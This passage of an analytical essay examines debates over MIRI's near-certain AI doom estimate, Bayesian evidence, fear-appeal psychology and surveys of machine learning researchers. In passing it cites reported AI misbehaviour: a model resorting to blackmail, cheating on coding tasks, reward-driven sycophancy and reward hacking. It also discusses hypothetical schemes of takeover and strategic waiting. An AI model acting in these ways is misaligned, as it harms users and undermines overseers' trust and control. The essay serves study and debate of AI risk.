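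I think most readers will find the cookies persuasive at first, but the comparison is weaker than it looks.

People have eaten many cookies from coworkers and know that they are rarely poisoned, but nobody has experience with a superintelligence. A job interview is a closer analogy. An applicant who has rehearsed for weeks will seem pleasant whether or not they are, so the employer learns only a little from how pleasant they seem.

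Barnett and colleagues have a stronger argument about bad behaviour. The book's online supplement lists six kinds of episode as signs of "alien drives", including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. If such episodes raise the probability of a theory, their absence has to lower it. The effects can differ in size, since a rare and shocking event can justify a large change of mind and each uneventful day only a tiny one. But anyone who counts the blackmail as evidence also has to give some weight to years of ordinary helpfulness.

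The essay's claim that MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable is also in tension with another of its claims. According to the essay, the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, but this rarely happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and is doing badly. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K. answers that no known model could live independently or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On that account, the lack of such plots doesn't refute the theory, but critics also lose one of the few tests they thought they had.

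### Four complaints about one number

Critics who call near-certain doom unfalsifiable are usually making one or more of four complaints, only one of which is specific to extreme estimates.

The objection that the claim has no early consequences applies to every p(doom). Someone who says 5 percent because a superintelligence might turn out hostile also makes no prediction about next year's models. A single outcome can never refute a probability strictly between 0 and 100 percent. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 95 percent can call it luck, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Any test therefore has to rely on predictions from the theory behind the estimate.

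Other critics object that believers never change their minds. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, calls Yudkowsky and Soares "persistently unable to update their priors" in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in the magazine Asterisk. That is too strong as a general description, because MIRI's leaders have moved their estimates both up and down. But they did so after news about colleagues, politics and the pace of research, while critics are waiting for a change prompted by how AI systems behave. In principle, the complaint could apply as easily to someone whose estimate is 5 percent as to someone whose estimate is 95 percent.

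Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5 percent, found a more specific fault in 2023. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* examines a podcast remark in which Yudkowsky granted that he must be wrong about something, but added his usual comparison with rockets, where mistakes seldom help. Pope replies that Yudkowsky is a bystander listing reasons the rocket will fail, not its builder, so if he is wrong about rockets, its chances improve. Pope allows that Yudkowsky may have meant the optimists' mistakes, in which case the remark makes sense.

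The complaint that nobody has shown how to calculate the number applies to almost every p(doom) in circulation, and Yudkowsky at least tells people to stop asking him for one. Pope gives detailed reasons for optimism but doesn't derive 5 percent from them. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the Mechanize essay, one commenter put the chance that a single being would dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, and called this upper bound "just a guess".

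Only the complaint that the number is too extreme for the evidence applies specifically to estimates above 90 percent, and it applies equally to estimates very close to zero. A review published by Lawfare in December 2025 argues that the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not—and perhaps cannot—conclusively settle": how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If doom requires three independent things to go wrong, each has to be about 97 percent likely for the combined probability to exceed 90 percent.

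Pessimists apply the same arithmetic to survival, which they think requires several things to go right. If survival has three independent requirements, each 46 percent likely to be met, the chance of doom is 90 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which outcome requires the longer list of conditions, and it is easy to manipulate a list's length by splitting or merging its items.

A defender of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident in the whole series of optimistic claims, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance and that he wasn't arguing against one. A 10 percent chance of ruin would be alarming, but an argument for it doesn't establish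 near-certainty.

### From 95 percent to 5

Probability theory gives an exact answer to how much evidence a pessimist would need to become an optimist. The rule is that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other. A 95 percent chance of doom means odds of 19 to 1. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. To move from the first figure to the second, a person needs evidence that is 19 × 19 = 361 times as probable if the optimist is right. Starting from the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist, the ratio is 3,781.

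One observation would easily be enough. If somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and everyone was still alive and well years later, the pessimists would have lost the argument. They think the attempt would kill everyone, so they can hardly recommend it as an experiment. What remains is weaker evidence that people can collect in advance. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how quickly such evidence could add up:

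| Observation | Chance if the optimist is right | Chance if the pessimist is right | Ratio | Number needed to reach 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model behaves well in ordinary use | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 62 |
| A year passes without a blatant takeover attempt by a weaker system | 99% | 70% | 1.4 | 17 |
| A reliable method of reading a model's goals finds the intended ones | 90% | 30% | 3 | 6 |

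The last column generously assumes that the observations are independent. A million pleasant conversations with one model are closer to one observation than to a million. Methods of reading a model's goals would provide the most valuable evidence, but researchers would first have to agree that the methods worked.

S.K.'s reply makes the pessimist's view harder to test, as the row about takeover attempts shows. Suppose the pessimist decides that weaker systems wouldn't attempt a takeover anyway, and raises the 70 percent to 99. The ratio falls to 1, and no number of years without an attempt will change the pessimist's mind. The reply may well be correct, since a system that understood its situation would have reason to wait. But a pessimist who relies on it has to look elsewhere for evidence that could prove them wrong.

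Someone at 5 percent would likewise need evidence 361 times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's to reach 95 percent. Barnett has pointed to earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. A pessimist will answer that none of them was smarter than its makers. Neither side got its starting estimate from an experiment.

The optimist and the pessimist no longer need equally strong evidence when a decision is at stake. Suppose both agree that governments should halt AI development if the chance of doom is above 25 percent. An optimist at 5 percent needs a likelihood ratio of only 6.3 to change sides, whereas a pessimist at 95 percent needs 57. In the table, a single blatant takeover attempt is 30 times as probable on the pessimist's view as on the optimist's, so seeing one would move the optimist from 5 percent to about 61. The optimist can therefore say what would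 change their vote, which is much harder for a pessimist who expects no warning.

### Confidence about the end, vagueness about the path

Yudkowsky had worked out a reply to the demand for early predictions long before the book. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay from 2008, he argues that one can be confident of a chess game's result while knowing almost nothing about the moves. He imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either of them. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it implies that Kasparov will win.

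The distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Nobody can tell when a particular radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

These examples show that such a forecast can be reasonable, but not that MIRI's is. The chess and atomic decay predictions rest on past results, since Kasparov had a long record of beating grandmasters and physicists have watched many atoms decay. The chess example also assumes two players who want opposite results. It supports the claim that a superintelligence would win a fight with humanity, but alignment researchers disagree about whether there would be a fight. People who can predict an end state can also usually predict something on the way to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth next year, for example, can say where it will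 appear in the sky next month.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), alignment researcher Max Harms disputes Collier's argument that people will get more than one try at aligning AI if it improves gradually. He compares the situation to a killer asteroid that astronomers detect late. Engineers have plenty of relevant experience with spacecraft, but they still get only one real attempt to deflect it, because a failure would be global and irreversible. In his view, experience with weaker AI systems would also help, but people would still get only one real attempt at alignment.

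Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous system will also be the first to invest heavily in scheming or will closely resemble current ones. This uncertainty makes him more worried. It also means that his view fits the evidence whether or not weak systems scheme. He thinks developers are already seeing "a steady trickle of red flags", none blatant enough to make most of the people involved change course.

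### Predictions that can be checked

Some of Yudkowsky's predictions about the path to catastrophe were specific enough to be proved wrong. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) cites his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A missed date is a reason to trust the forecaster's confidence less, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

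A prediction about the speed of AI progress matters more. According to Collier, Yudkowsky expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. Chatbots could hold an ordinary conversation by the end of 2022, and by late 2026 the strongest systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Four years is short compared with the seven decades researchers took to build those chatbots. But the prediction did badly on the point that matters for safety, because companies had time to release several generations of models, watch them go wrong and repair them.

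Yudkowsky did better in a 2021 debate with Christiano about whether AI would improve smoothly or in jumps. The two continued the discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Christiano kept asking for specifics, such as what a graph of chess programs' strength over time would look like, and whether it would show a noticeable jump when neural networks arrived. The two men found one question with a deadline, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance, and Christiano about 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

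The result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure, so it favours him by a ratio of 2. This is evidence from a fair test, but it would take eight or nine such results to reach 361. The evidence also concerns how fast AI improves, so Christiano could lose every bet of this kind and still be right that alignment is manageable.

The predictions most central to MIRI's case concern what happens when people reward an AI for a sign of what they want. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might fill the universe with "tiny molecular smiley-faces". Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but points out that the objection depends on beliefs about powerful minds that are hard to articulate and test.

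ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update in 2025, which was a mild version of the experiment. S.K. attributes this to a reward biased towards flattering the user. The episode fits Yudkowsky's general worry well, since the system learned to please people at the expense of helping them. The word "alien" is less apt, because flattery is a familiar human vice, and Barnett and colleagues say the same of everything else on the supplement's list. S.K.'s better example of alien behaviour is the odd persona, obsessed with spirals, that GPT-4o developed with some users, which few people would recognise from human life.

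Researchers had also known for years that rewards can produce unintended behaviour. A commenter on the Mechanize essay cites a 1998 paper, published before MIRI was founded, in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. A machine learning researcher can therefore accept that rewards produce unintended behaviour without crediting MIRI with special foresight, and the sycophancy of 2025 fits a p(doom) of 10 percent about as well as one of 95 percent.

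### An old conclusion in a new book

Reviewers who wanted evidence from modern AI hoped to find it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had expected a detailed account of how current systems work and why advanced versions might be dangerous, but didn't get it. MacAskill, commenting on the reply to his review, said he was disappointed mainly because he had seen the book as its authors' chance to give the strongest version of their arguments.

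Collier's complaint is the most precise. When Yudkowsky formed his views in the 2000s, he imagined programmers writing an AI by hand, and he was for years highly sceptical of neural networks. In an old essay that Pope quotes, he called it "science by voodoo doll" to expect a machine to think because its parts resembled a brain's. He has since admitted that he was wrong about neural networks. But in the second chapter of the book, he and Soares argue that we should expect strange and uncontrollable values because companies grow AI systems instead of designing them line by line. Collier points out that Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI systems. The counterarguments he and Soares answer in chapter five were also all available by 2008.

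A conclusion can remain valid when the technology changes. The laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of both steam and diesel engines, so physicists had no reason to reconsider them when diesel arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares think their conclusion similarly applies to any sufficiently capable system that pursues goals. Harms adds that the core of their case doesn't depend on a sudden leap in intelligence, and that the takeover story in the book deliberately features AIs that can't improve themselves much.

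The difficulty with the comparison to thermodynamics is that engineers have tested thermodynamics on countless engines, while this thesis has had no comparable test. And if the conclusion doesn't depend on how people build AI, facts about how they build it now can't do much to support it. Collier calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence" because the authors cite facts about present systems when these help and rely on pure reason when they don't. Machine learning researchers are likely to notice this more than other readers, because the chapters they could check are those on present systems, and the authors' confidence turns out not to depend on those chapters.

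### Why some researchers leave the claim out altogether

People at MIRI count a good argument as evidence. A mathematician can learn something new without making any observations. One commenter on the Mechanize essay argued that warnings about AI have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter also complained that when somebody does demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the demonstration as a toy, even though it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible.

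People who train neural networks have a particular reason to be wary of this approach. Classical learning theory implied that very large networks would memorise their training data and fail on anything new. According to Pope, theorists readily explained why deep learning couldn't work, and most began to revise their assumptions only after it did. Yudkowsky's intuitions about the field have sometimes been wrong too. He once cited generative adversarial networks, a method of training AI to produce images, as too finicky to have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, had got them working in less than a day.

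Experiments don't always help, because the two camps disagree about what would count as a result. Pope describes the debate over "optimization demons", hypothetical patterns that exploit flaws in a training process to preserve themselves. One researcher constructed a case in which gradient descent produced such a pattern, but it looked nothing like ordinary deep learning. About two and a half years later, another raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, still tiny by modern standards, and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems are less prone to the problem. People continued to interpret both experiments differently. In computer security, by contrast, someone who claims to have broken a system can usually prove it by getting in.

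Under these conditions, a researcher may leave extinction off the list of outcomes they think about, as a claim nobody can work on yet, rather than assign it a low probability. They might write 5 percent on a questionnaire and still plan their career as if the figure were zero. This matters for anyone trying to persuade them. A person who really believes 5 percent will multiply it by eight billion lives, or update it on the next piece of evidence, and may reach a new conclusion. A researcher who has set the question aside has no estimate to reason from, and hearing a colleague say 99 percent doesn't give them a way to start.

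*Book Review*, published in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer described an Anthropic experiment that might count against this criticism. Models had to grade transcripts after being told that a negative judgement would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author, and they gave positive judgements about 74 percent of the time. When positive judgements led to the punishment instead, the models, which had no memory of the first exercise, gave positive judgements 3 percent of the time. The reviewer thought this suggested that models might be starting to want things.

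## The objection that the framing discourages effort

Some of the sharpest criticism of "Death with Dignity" came from people who were ready to believe that humanity was probably doomed but objected to what Yudkowsky told people to do with that belief. They feared that talk of dying would demotivate the people whose work might improve the odds. If they are right, a researcher could accept all of MIRI's arguments and still do less for alignment after reading the post.

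### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, a computer security specialist, proposed an alternative within days. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to raise the log odds of survival. He thinks "dying with dignity" is a bad mindset for doing so and calls it "demotivating and depressing".

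His own phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards, called outs, could still win the game, and play so that drawing one of them is enough. Limiting the damage each turn is tempting, but it usually means losing slowly. Suppose a cautious move guarantees two more turns but can't lead to a win, while a bold one loses at once unless the next card is one of four outs in a deck of 40. The bold move wins 10 percent of the time, so a player who cares only about winning should make it.

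Ladish thinks this is Yudkowsky's strategy under a different name, but that the name matters. He pictures a Magic player in a bad position as careful and engaged, and a person dying with dignity as peaceful and no longer fighting. He also wants to keep hope. Thinking about a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning, and he sees no conflict between that and accepting grim probabilities.

Planning around an unlikely event sounds like the habit Yudkowsky warned against, in which people assume that their scheme will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. Ladish replies that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. It is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others will probably go wrong, as long as one accounts for those odds when deciding what the work is worth.

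For example, suppose humanity survives if researchers find a way to align AI, companies adopt it and governments stop everyone else. A researcher can raise the chance of the discovery from 10 percent to 20, and each of the other two steps has a 20 percent chance. The work then raises the whole plan's chance of success from 0.4 percent to 0.8, which is a good reason to do it. But suppose the quickest way to do the work would also cut the chance of surviving by some other route from 3 percent to 1.5. The researcher would then reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 1.5 percentage points to gain 0.4. Someone who assumed that companies and governments would cooperate would count the gain as 10 points and go ahead.

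Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the card game was a dangerous model because Magic players know what is in their decks, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People who think they have found the only out may wreck several others they never noticed. One critic also expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to interfere with one another. Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs and was working on things an out might require. He worried more about a shortage of plans than about dangerous ones, partly because people drawn to destructive schemes tend to carry them out badly. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, although it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

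The same discussion included a good defence of the dignity framing. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at roughly zero, people can't tell which is most likely to save the world, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. A laboratory that tests a model for deception before releasing it is plainly behaving better than one that doesn't, even if nobody can say how much the test raises the chance of survival.

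The most direct evidence for Ladish's objection is his report that a leading alignment researcher had just told him their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that all plans would fail. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, and Ladish didn't know how large the effect was. But it concerns a working specialist, whereas most other evidence on the subject comes from the general public.

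### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagreed with both Yudkowsky's estimate and his mood. In 2023, under the label "success without dignity", he argued that humanity has a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

Karnofsky's story begins with AI systems of roughly human ability, which he thinks may be easy to align. A model trained on human writing probably learns what it means to do what a supervisor hopes for, so modest further training might make it behave that way. Companies could also take some fairly crude precautions, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, attacking their own models to find flaws, and training models on their internal states as well as their answers. He accepts that each of these might fail.

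If the alignment methods worked, aligned systems would greatly outnumber misaligned ones and could do much of the remaining research. They might find an alignment method that takes few resources and also works on more powerful AI. They might also demonstrate the danger well enough to persuade governments to regulate AI strictly, or repair security holes so quickly that rogue systems can't spread.

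Karnofsky considers three objections and thinks each is less than 50 percent likely to be right: AI might surpass its supervisors before they have aligned a human-level version, human-level AI might develop ambitions of its own, or a few misaligned systems might do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. If the objections are independent and each has a probability just under one half, the chance that all three are wrong is about one in eight. Someone with a p(doom) of 85 percent could therefore accept most of his argument. He also writes that he could imagine becoming about 70 percent confident in Soares's view after much more thought, but he doubts that most people have grounds for certainty.

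Part of his case is weaker now. He was somewhat reassured that the best models of early 2023 learned almost entirely by imitating text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for its results. He guessed that this would get worse, and companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

Karnofsky's practical advice matters more to a machine learning researcher than his percentages do. People who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to conclude that little matters except buying time and supporting rare geniuses. He thinks many ordinary contributions help, including knowledge of current AI systems, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He compares humanity's likely defences to a bed net with gaping holes, which may still prevent malaria. He thinks effort is most valuable when things could go either way, which agrees with the arithmetic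 of log odds, and he doesn't mean to make anyone relax.

### What readers said

In one of the most highly rated replies to "Death with Dignity", the LessWrong user AI_WAIFU wrote that the post's goal was "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. AI_WAIFU expected the attitude to push people into "ineffective doomerism", and intended instead to think carefully, make a plan and get to work. Another reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on coping. The reader guessed that perhaps 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers were badly hurt by thinking about doom every day, but gave no data.

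Other readers had the opposite reaction. One wrote that the post and a report on an unsolved alignment problem had made them realise that "we actually have no idea what to do" and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A second had also decided not to leave the problem to the experts. A third, who had ADHD, felt more motivated by the thought of dying soon and suspected that looking for a way to prevent catastrophe could be more worthwhile than their well-paid job.

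The convinced reader appears to have written a follow-up, which shows how limited the effect of such a conversion may be. They planned to spend four days thinking about alignment and expected it to remain a hobby, because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. The original post had motivated them, but the suggestions for what to do, including helping to teach an introductory course, came from another user.

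A colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought they guarded against different mistakes, since optimists can lose touch with reality and pessimists can lose motivation. He advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked. He said he wouldn't recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future, because minds differ so much.

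These comments show that the post discouraged some people and energised others, but not which reaction was more common, because the commenters were self-selected. A machine learning researcher who read the title and dismissed the author as a crank would probably not have commented, and one who had never heard of LessWrong would not have voted on the comments either. Most of the comments also describe feelings and intentions from the first days after publication. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the newly motivated readers were still working on alignment a year later.

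### When fear leads to action

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people act on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to change behaviour. According to an influential theory, frightened people deal with the danger if they believe that the recommended remedy works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or disparaging the person who raised it.

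Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supports this theory. It found that strong fear appeals produced the most behaviour change when paired with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensive responses when paired with low-efficacy ones. On this evidence, a message that predicts near-certain death and casts doubt on every remedy seems likely to cause avoidance.

Later and larger reviews make the danger look smaller. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This puts the average person who saw the message ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information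 in Fear Appeals* (2022), Bigsby and Albarracín looked only at intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, and separated self-efficacy from response efficacy.

| Review | What the frightening message included | Effect in standard deviations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A statement about efficacy of either kind | 0.43 | 92 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | No statement about efficacy | 0.21 | 154 |
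| Bigsby and Albarracín | A claim that the remedy works | 0.35 | 81 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing about whether the remedy works | 0.18 | 60 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | A claim that the remedy may fail | 0.23 | 17 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | A claim that the remedy is hard to carry out | 0.09 | 10 |

A message that offers a working remedy is about twice as effective as one that doesn't, but even a message without a remedy usually has some effect. Telling people that the remedy may fail made no significant difference compared with saying nothing about it. Messages saying the remedy may fail are the closest category to the dignity post, but there are only 17 comparisons, and some of the messages are very mild. One told participants that it is possible to catch HIV even while using a condom, which is much milder than telling them that survival is unattainable.

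The reviews disagree about self-efficacy. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a more sceptical summary of six earlier meta-analyses, concludes that people need information about coping more than about the threat, and above all need to believe they can carry out the remedy. But Bigsby and Albarracín found that adding such reassurance made no measurable difference.

Three smaller results from Tannenbaum and colleagues are relevant to a near-certain p(doom). Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though the estimated difference was uncertain (−0.05, with a range of −0.34 to 0.24). If this applies to AI, warning that doom is near-certain would gain little over warning that the risk is grave. Fear appeals were also about twice as effective for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising, and moving into alignment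 research takes years of repeated effort. When a message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who is proud of building more capable AI might be in a similar position, but the effect was too uncertain for the reviewers to conclude that such messages work any worse than others.

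### Sharing the bad news and doing the work

About four fifths of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health, where people can often protect themselves. The average effect was only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, where one person's action barely changes the danger. AI risk is more like these problems than like a health threat such as tetanus.

The largest relevant experiment concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions suggested by experts on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to an intervention or a control group. According to *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a companion analysis, the control group read a passage of literature. Participants then rated their agreement with statements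 about the seriousness of climate change and the need for action. They could also do a tedious task, searching screens of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers had trees planted in return.

A different intervention worked best for each outcome. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief by 2.3 percent, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 percent. A "doom and gloom" message designed to cause negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1 percent. But none of the 11 interventions increased the amount of tedious work people did, and several reduced it, including the doom message. That message also lowered support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical about climate change.

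If AI researchers respond in the same way, predicting near-certain doom would get people talking but do little to get them working. It might also alienate the sceptics among them. But *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, a later study of people's willingness to exert effort for the climate, found some evidence in favour of the same doom and gloom message, though the evidence was more consistent for making the problem feel closer and for challenging people's faith in the existing system. Researchers therefore haven't reliably repeated the result behind the claim that gloom reduces effort.

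### Experiments with AI warnings

Recent experiments on AI warnings mostly measure belief. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet with extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. The 97 people in the final sample came to see AI's effect on society less positively, and the evidence for this shift was overwhelming. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Safety testing is one of the available remedies, so the warning may have weakened their belief that something can be done. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. It was unclear whether the readers became more worried about losing control of AI.

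Opinions shifted more at a Harvard talk and discussion about extinction risk, where the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The respondents had chosen to attend, and the study did not record whether they later acted on their views. Those more familiar with the subject changed their minds less, so specialists may shift less than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read safety material showed only a slight and inconclusive shift.

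Some critics fear that talk of extinction discourages work on the harm AI does now by distracting people from it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The participants remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is evidence against such distraction among the public, but it doesn't show how researchers divide their time.

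Specialists differ from these samples in ways that could push the result in either direction. Well over half the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review consisted of university students, most of whom could adopt the recommended remedy, whereas alignment researchers have to invent theirs. They can also judge for themselves whether a technical approach looks promising, so Yudkowsky's dismissal of it may affect them less. But unlike people warned about tetanus, some of them help to create the danger, which gives them a reason to reject the warning.

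### A remedy and a role

By the standards of fear-appeal research, the dignity post described an extreme threat and denied that any known remedy would work. Yudkowsky addressed this problem by changing the goal from survival to dignity. Work that almost certainly won't save humanity can still add dignity, so readers who accept that goal have an effective remedy. The post offered no such remedy to readers like AI_WAIFU, who wanted to survive and didn't value dignity.

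The post offered researchers even less of a role. Yudkowsky had no advice for newcomers, and Bensinger's more practical suggestions were in the comments. A machine learning researcher would have found more to do in Karnofsky's essay, which values ordinary technical skill, or in Ladish's, which at least treats searching for a workable plan as part of the job.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, gives another reason why pessimism might weaken effort. It argues that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, which makes investments in preventing extinction less attractive. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving to enjoy a benefit that arrives in 30 years. At 10 percent a year, the chance is about 4 percent. A young researcher might reasonably refuse to spend five years on a doctorate in alignment if the world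 will probably end before the training becomes useful.

The argument depends on how much of the risk the work could remove. Suppose a project would eliminate a danger that has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. The project raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points if there is no other danger, but by only 5 if a separate, unavoidable danger has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. A high p(doom) therefore discourages effort mainly when people think their work can't affect most of the danger, which is what Yudkowsky told them about nearly all existing research.

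### The cost of false hope

MIRI's defenders reply that hope can also lead people to waste effort. In the comments on the dignity post, one of them imagined somebody who devotes their life to building a time machine because it would be immensely valuable, and can't bear to give up as the evidence against it grows. That person would achieve more with a smaller ambition. The defender accepted that an honest account of the situation might make fewer people want to help, but objected to lying for the sake of morale. Telling people that alignment is easy may attract researchers, but it also reassures AI companies that they can safely carry on because somebody else is handling the danger.

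Whether a blunt message does more good than a hopeful one depends on how many people it puts off and how much it improves the work of those who remain. Suppose a hopeful message recruits 100 researchers, and 10 percent of them choose projects that could help. If a blunt message recruits only 40, but 30 percent of them choose such projects, it produces 12 useful researchers instead of 10. If it recruits only 30, it produces 9. Nobody has measured either effect for "Death with Dignity". The calculation also leaves out people like the researcher Ladish spoke to, who was already in the field and lost motivation.

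The reply argues well against false hope, but Ladish and Karnofsky weren't offering any. Karnofsky sincerely believed that the odds were better than Yudkowsky thought. Ladish didn't ask Yudkowsky to change his estimate, only to stop organising people's motivation around dying. Yudkowsky could have stated his p(doom) honestly and still ended the post with a list of tasks for people who build neural networks.

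MIRI's later campaign does offer a remedy, an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Its leaders don't expect to get one, but they can explain how it would keep people alive. The campaign also asks much less of machine learning researchers than the field did in 2022. They can support a halt by signing a statement or speaking to a politician, without changing careers, and frightening messages have been best at promoting one-time actions like these.

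## What machine learning researchers knew, said and believed

Whether MIRI's pessimism drove machine learning researchers away from alignment depends on whether the message reached them and whether those it reached lost interest. If they did, it also matters whether the cause was the near-certain estimate, the talk of dying or Yudkowsky himself. Surveys are most useful for showing whether the message reached researchers, although none seems to have asked them whether they had read "Death with Dignity".

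### How much of the vocabulary got through

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* provides the nearest thing to a measure of MIRI's readership. Severin Field asked AI experts how well they knew some of the ideas in the alignment literature. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and one in six worked in industry. Only 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

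The survey covered four terms, the most general of which was the alignment problem. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are becoming more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. MIRI's case relies heavily on it. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

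| Term | Had at most heard of it | Knew a little | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field reports the figures in the outer columns, and the middle column is the remainder. Field mistakenly writes in the paper's abstract that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the other 63 percent had at least heard the name. Field doesn't report how many had never heard of it.

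Even the corrected figures may overstate how little researchers knew, because people can hold an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Specialists can also be unfamiliar with terms from their own field. Some 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, the textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on its training data, though many of them must do this every week.

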